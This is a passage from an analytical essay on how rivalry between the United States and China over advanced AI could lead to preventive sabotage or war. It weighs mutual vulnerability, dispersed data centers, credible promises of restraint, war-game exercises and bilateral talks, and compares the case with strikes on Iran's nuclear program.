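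One plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly already knows the technology works. It may also have used the technology to improve its defenses, and so fear retaliation less. A follower has to decide earlier, when AGI is still a forecast, and may hope to catch up by copying or stealing the leader's models.

In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes a later version of the study on what makes a preventive attack likely. A government would consider how large and sudden a shift in power it expects, how well an attack would work, how much it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. An attack is more likely to work if the rival's AI project is exposed. If only the rival's project is exposed, the attacker also loses less, because the rival cannot damage the attacker's project in return. But dispersing a project does not protect the attacker's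 cities.

Judged by hardware, the United States and China are closest to the case where only the follower is exposed, because China has less compute and would take longer to replace it. Their vulnerability to covert cyberattacks and theft is more equal, and Taiwan remains a weakness for both. American sabotage is therefore a greater danger to China's project than Chinese sabotage is to America's. But the United States does not need to bomb anything while it has a large lead and can restrict China's supply of chips.

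That could change if China found a way to make fast progress with fewer chips. An American government that had counted on a long lead might then have only months to decide whether to give it up. China would face a hard decision earlier if it concluded that the United States was about to win. It would have little hope of stopping the American project by sabotage alone, so it would have to accept the result or threaten a wider war.

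Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either government would start such a war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government would be more likely to take that risk again if a rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves rapidly.

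They call war one of three dangers of an AI race, along with being overtaken by a rival and losing control of superintelligence. Governments that don't take superintelligence seriously are less likely to start a preventive war, but they are also less careful about losing control. If leaders begin to take it seriously, they may become both more cautious about their own projects and more frightened of their rivals'.

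### The comparison with Iran

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran supports part of their argument, that governments will act against a project they think could endanger them later. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear program before Iran had built a weapon, and they had tried sabotage long before that. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the two countries, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium.

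Iran is a less encouraging example of deterrence. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran went on to install more. Iran showed the clearest restraint after a 2015 agreement in which it accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. It kept enriching uranium under threat of attack until Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That did not settle the dispute, and they attacked Iran again in February 2026.

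Threats may still have helped keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. American intelligence agencies judged in early 2025 that it was not building one. But if they were right, stopping short of a bomb did not protect Iran from attack. A government with an exposed AI project could conclude that holding back would not protect it either.

The two cases also differ in ways that make sabotage of an AI project harder. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and most of its enrichment took place at a few sites. It also could not destroy its attackers' nuclear programs in return, so it most resembled an exposed follower. An attack on American or Chinese data centers would have to hit many more targets and could lead to nuclear war. Even Iran retaliated elsewhere, by striking data centers in the Gulf.

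So the comparison is useful mainly for a strong state that wants to hold back a weaker one, though the record suggests that the stronger state might have to keep attacking. The comparison provides little evidence about whether two nuclear powers could restrain each other.

### Keeping both projects exposed

MAIM's defenders want both projects to remain vulnerable. Delaney lists policies that would follow from preferring mutual vulnerability to an American race for superintelligence. Governments could build data centers far from cities and military bases, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see more of a project and disrupt it without missiles. The comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay goes further and suggests that states might agree to centralize their compute, or threaten to sabotage any project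 that began to build a large underground data center.

Of the four combinations in the example, only mutual exposure allows fear of sabotage to restrain both sides. But a state with a safer project would have to give up a race worth 70 for mutual restraint worth 0. The United States would give up most of its advantage over China and make its models easier to steal. It might accept this if it feared losing control of superintelligence, or thought China would otherwise go to war. Fear of sabotage alone would not be enough, since a state with a safer project has little of it.

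Equal exposure would also be hard to measure. Two countries could each put their chips in ten large data centers and still be unequally exposed if one could replace its losses in half the time. Governments would have to keep adjusting the arrangement as chips and algorithms improved, and each would suspect the other of keeping hidden reserves.

### Making both projects harder to attack

RAND researchers have proposed the opposite approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. Mazarr makes a similar proposal that also includes American and Chinese pledges not to attack each other's AI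 progress.

Mazarr thinks resilience could restore some of the logic of nuclear deterrence, since dispersed data centers would make a first strike on AI pointless. Dispersal would also give a government more time to check whether a report of sabotage was true.

But resilience would not stop a race, and in the example two safer states both race. Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country gains control over the other. If he is right, falling behind is less dangerous, and few governments will think preventing it is worth a war. But if automated research produces a large lead within months, resilient data centers will protect the leader while it extends that lead.

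The effect of resilience also depends on which country achieves it. If the United States dispersed its project and China could not, the leading American project would be safer while China's remained exposed. China would have less hope of stopping the American project by limited means, and might turn to nuclear threats sooner. Resilience is most likely to calm the rivalry if both countries achieve it at about the same time, which would probably require the United States to tolerate China's efforts to protect its chips.

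### Promises, exercises and talks

A leader can also reduce the follower's fear of losing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. In the example, the exposed state stops racing if its loss from falling behind drops from 30 to below 20. A promise could have that effect even if the exposed state did not fully believe it.

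The promise would be hard to make credible because the United States would make it before gaining overwhelming power and have to keep it afterward. A future government might have different aims, and a penalty that seems large today might look trivial to a country that could dominate the world. Patell and Guest suggest adding practical obstacles, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. They think a convincing commitment would be very hard if everyone knew that the United States would gain such power, but more feasible if China were unsure about both American capabilities and intentions.

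CNAS's proposed exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project would help American officials find out what they could do. They might learn that their attack plans would cause only a short delay, or that they had no good way to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. But planning only for American intervention would prepare the United States only for the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely, in which the side that is ahead protects its position. Officials should also play the Chinese side and practice responding to sabotage whose source is uncertain. If Chinese leaders heard about the exercise, they could become more afraid of an attack, so American officials would need to explain its purpose.

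Talks would be most useful if both projects were exposed, or if both governments feared losing control of AI, since each would then want to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. Abraham and colleagues stress that this requires a way to verify what the other side is doing. The dialogue on nuclear risks agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 could prevent some misunderstandings during a crisis. It would not give a government with a dispersed project a reason to stop racing unless it also convinced that government that winning was dangerous.
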